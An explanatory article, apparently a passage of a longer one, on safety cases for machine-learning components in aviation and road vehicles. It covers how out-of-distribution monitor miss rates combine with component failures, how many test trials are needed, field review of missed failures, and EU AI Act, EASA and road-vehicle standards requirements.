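The monitor misses only 10 failures in 100, but about 16 cause danger. If engineers cut the misses to 1 in 100, about 8 failures still cause danger, roughly half as many as before. The pilot's 98% must also be measured with realistic alarms, at the moments when the network tends to fail. A complete safety case also counts the harm from false alarms.

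Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can support the safety argument well before the system is in use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers can use it to look for gaps in the training data and decide whether a model is ready for release. In operation, an alarm can trigger a fallback, and a lasting shift in the inputs can be a reason to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

They also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, as some researchers do. A component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. Most research on out-of-distribution inputs examines their effect on the component rather than on the whole system. A safety case doesn't cover operation outside the declared conditions, even if the system happens to work there.

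### When the two rates multiply

If a component fails in 1% of cases and its monitor misses 10% of failures, both go wrong together in 0.1% of cases. This holds only if engineers measured the 10% on the component's own failures:

P(both fail) = P(component fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the component fails)

A monitor's miss rate can be misleading if it was measured on difficult images other than those the network fails on in use. For example, a network might fail on 1% of images, with half of the failures on visibly damaged images and half on ordinary-looking ones. If the monitor misses 10% of the failures on damaged images and 90% of the rest, it misses half of all failures, so 0.5% of images produce an undetected failure. A team that tested the monitor only on damaged images would expect 0.1%.

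The miss rate can also change when the component improves. Say a network makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a monitor catches 90 of them. Engineers use the monitor to find weak spots, then retrain the network, which removes 80 of those 90 errors. The monitor still misses 10 of the 20 errors left, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate would put undetected errors at 0.02% of cases, when the true rate is 0.1%. Engineers therefore need to retest the monitor after each such change.

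Component and monitor often fail together because they share something:

- **A camera.** Dirt on the lens can hide an obstacle from both.
- **A network.** Hodge and colleagues use the term "filter" for a detector that is part of the model it checks. A filter is efficient, but its performance is tightly coupled to the model's.
- **Training data.** A "wrapper" is a separate algorithm around the model, but it may learn from the same examples. In one study they review, wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced the performance of 20 OOD detectors. Many could not separate familiar images that the classifier got wrong from foreign ones.

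A simple formula from reliability engineering shows how much a shared cause matters. If a share β of the component's failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest, it misses β + (1 − β)m of all failures. With β at 5%, reducing m from 10% to 1% cuts the share of all failures missed from 14.5% to about 6%. Reducing m to 0.1% only lowers it to 5.1%, so much further improvement requires removing the shared cause.

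Traditional safety monitors compare a system with a redundant source of information, such as a separate sensor, but Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. An aircraft could check its camera against a runway's radio beam, though a camera system is most useful at runways without one. Hodge and colleagues note that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are not sufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but they see a place for these methods in verification and in systems with low safety requirements.

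### How many failures a test needs

A monitor that has no misses in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If that rate is u, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper confidence bound, roughly 3/n. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%.

| Misses in the test | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
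|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

Each trial here is one failure of the component, and frames from the same approach do not count as separate trials. If the landing network fails on 1% of approaches, collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 approaches. A better component is harder to test, since one that fails once in 10,000 approaches needs about 3 million approaches to produce 300 failures. Engineers can produce failures faster in a simulator, but then they must show that the simulated failures resemble those in service.

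Repeating a test also weakens it. If a monitor fails and engineers adjust its threshold until it passes on the same cases, the bound no longer holds. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), EASA warns that going back to change the data or training may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation data. Splitting frames from one landing between these sets could meet that condition without making the sets independent.

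EASA also wants applicants to state a bound on the gap between a model's errors in development and in service. One classical bound uses the number of training examples, N, and the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a family of models is:

gap < √((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With d = 10,000, a million training images and δ = 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. It points instead to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

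### Conditions that nobody thought to test

The 3/n rule requires trials that represent the conditions in service. Engineers can sample fog, night and dirty lenses in the right proportions if they know how common each is, but they can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of. Hodge and colleagues warn that the long tail of unseen scenarios makes good coverage unlikely.

Leaving a few conditions out of a test can matter more than the test's statistical error. If 5% of failures in service come from conditions missing from the test, and the monitor misses all of those, a 1% miss rate in the test becomes about 6% in service. More trials under the same conditions would not reveal the difference.

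Data from service can help estimate how much is still unknown. The Good–Turing method, published in 1953, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events to estimate the share of future events that will be of a new kind. If a fleet's engineers sort 1,000 unusual events by kind and 20 kinds appear only once, the estimate is about 2%. The method assumes that events are independent and that the world isn't changing, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

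A missed failure produces no alarm, so to measure misses, an airline could review a random sample of approaches on which the monitor raised no alarm. If 4 of 2,000 such approaches contain network errors, and the monitor correctly raised alarms on 0.8% of all approaches, it misses about 20% of errors. With only four missed errors in the sample, the true figure could be between about 6% and 39%.

EASA's concept paper supports this kind of review by calling for recordings that can reveal deviations from expected behaviour whether or not an alarm sounded. The recordings should let investigators reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, where possible, before it. The developer should also watch for drift from the conditions it originally assumed. When a model moves to another airport or onto different hardware, the applicant can reuse some earlier evidence, but the monitoring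 and recording objectives apply again.

Field monitoring exposes people to the system while the evidence is still accumulating, so it works best as a check on a safety case that was already credible, perhaps with a small fleet or under restricted conditions at first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, noticing anomalies, resisting over-reliance, and overriding or stopping the system. The article therefore requires that overseers be informed, but it does not prescribe a particular display. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions for use to state the accuracy figures. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. Neither article specifically requires an OOD detector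 or sets a minimum success rate for the human response.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Neither article applies directly to aircraft or road vehicles, but lawmakers are meant to take the requirements into account in the rules for those sectors.

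### Aviation guidance and proposals

EASA's concept paper is guidance rather than law, but it is explicit about detection. An applicant should design the system to monitor whether:

- its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution
- its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- its confidence stays at the specified level

The system must be able to indicate its confidence, but its explanations to users need to include that confidence only "as needed". To address how people respond, EASA builds on an existing cockpit rule, CS 25.1302, meant to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that still occur. EASA found no equivalent set of human-factors requirements for air traffic control.

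*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, and proposes some. Engineers can therefore choose a suitable monitor, but two applicants could meet the same objective with monitors of very different quality.

Binding rules are still being developed. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 14 and 15. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal and did not list a second.

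The same paper lists performance monitoring, alerting, override and recovery as parts of EASA's framework, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That is a good question, but an applicant could answer it with an argument instead of a trial with pilots.

A proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026, would extend the guidance to operations with a remote user or no user. The safety case for these operations would depend much more heavily on the automatic fallback.

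The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint aviation standard that was still a draft in 2025. It is a process standard that mainly covers how developers build and verify a learned component and what records they keep, not a performance test for monitors or the people who respond to them.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It calls for a documented safety argument and covers measures during operation, which can include monitoring. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, built around the safety case. Developers who follow it must address how the product handles leaving its operational design domain and must track safety indicators in service, but the standard sets no minimum performance for a detector. Neither document prescribes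 a particular display or a minimum success rate for human takeovers.

The process that produced the UN rules for automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, also gave the safety case a central place. The March 2025 drafting papers listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems* cover the safety case and its assessment, in-service monitoring and reporting, and interactions with users. This approach relies more on the manufacturer's evidence than Regulation 157 does, which sets a fixed ten-second takeover period. It suits cars without a driver, but it makes the quality of the assessment crucial, because a reviewer has to notice when a manufacturer has multiplied two rates that are not independent.
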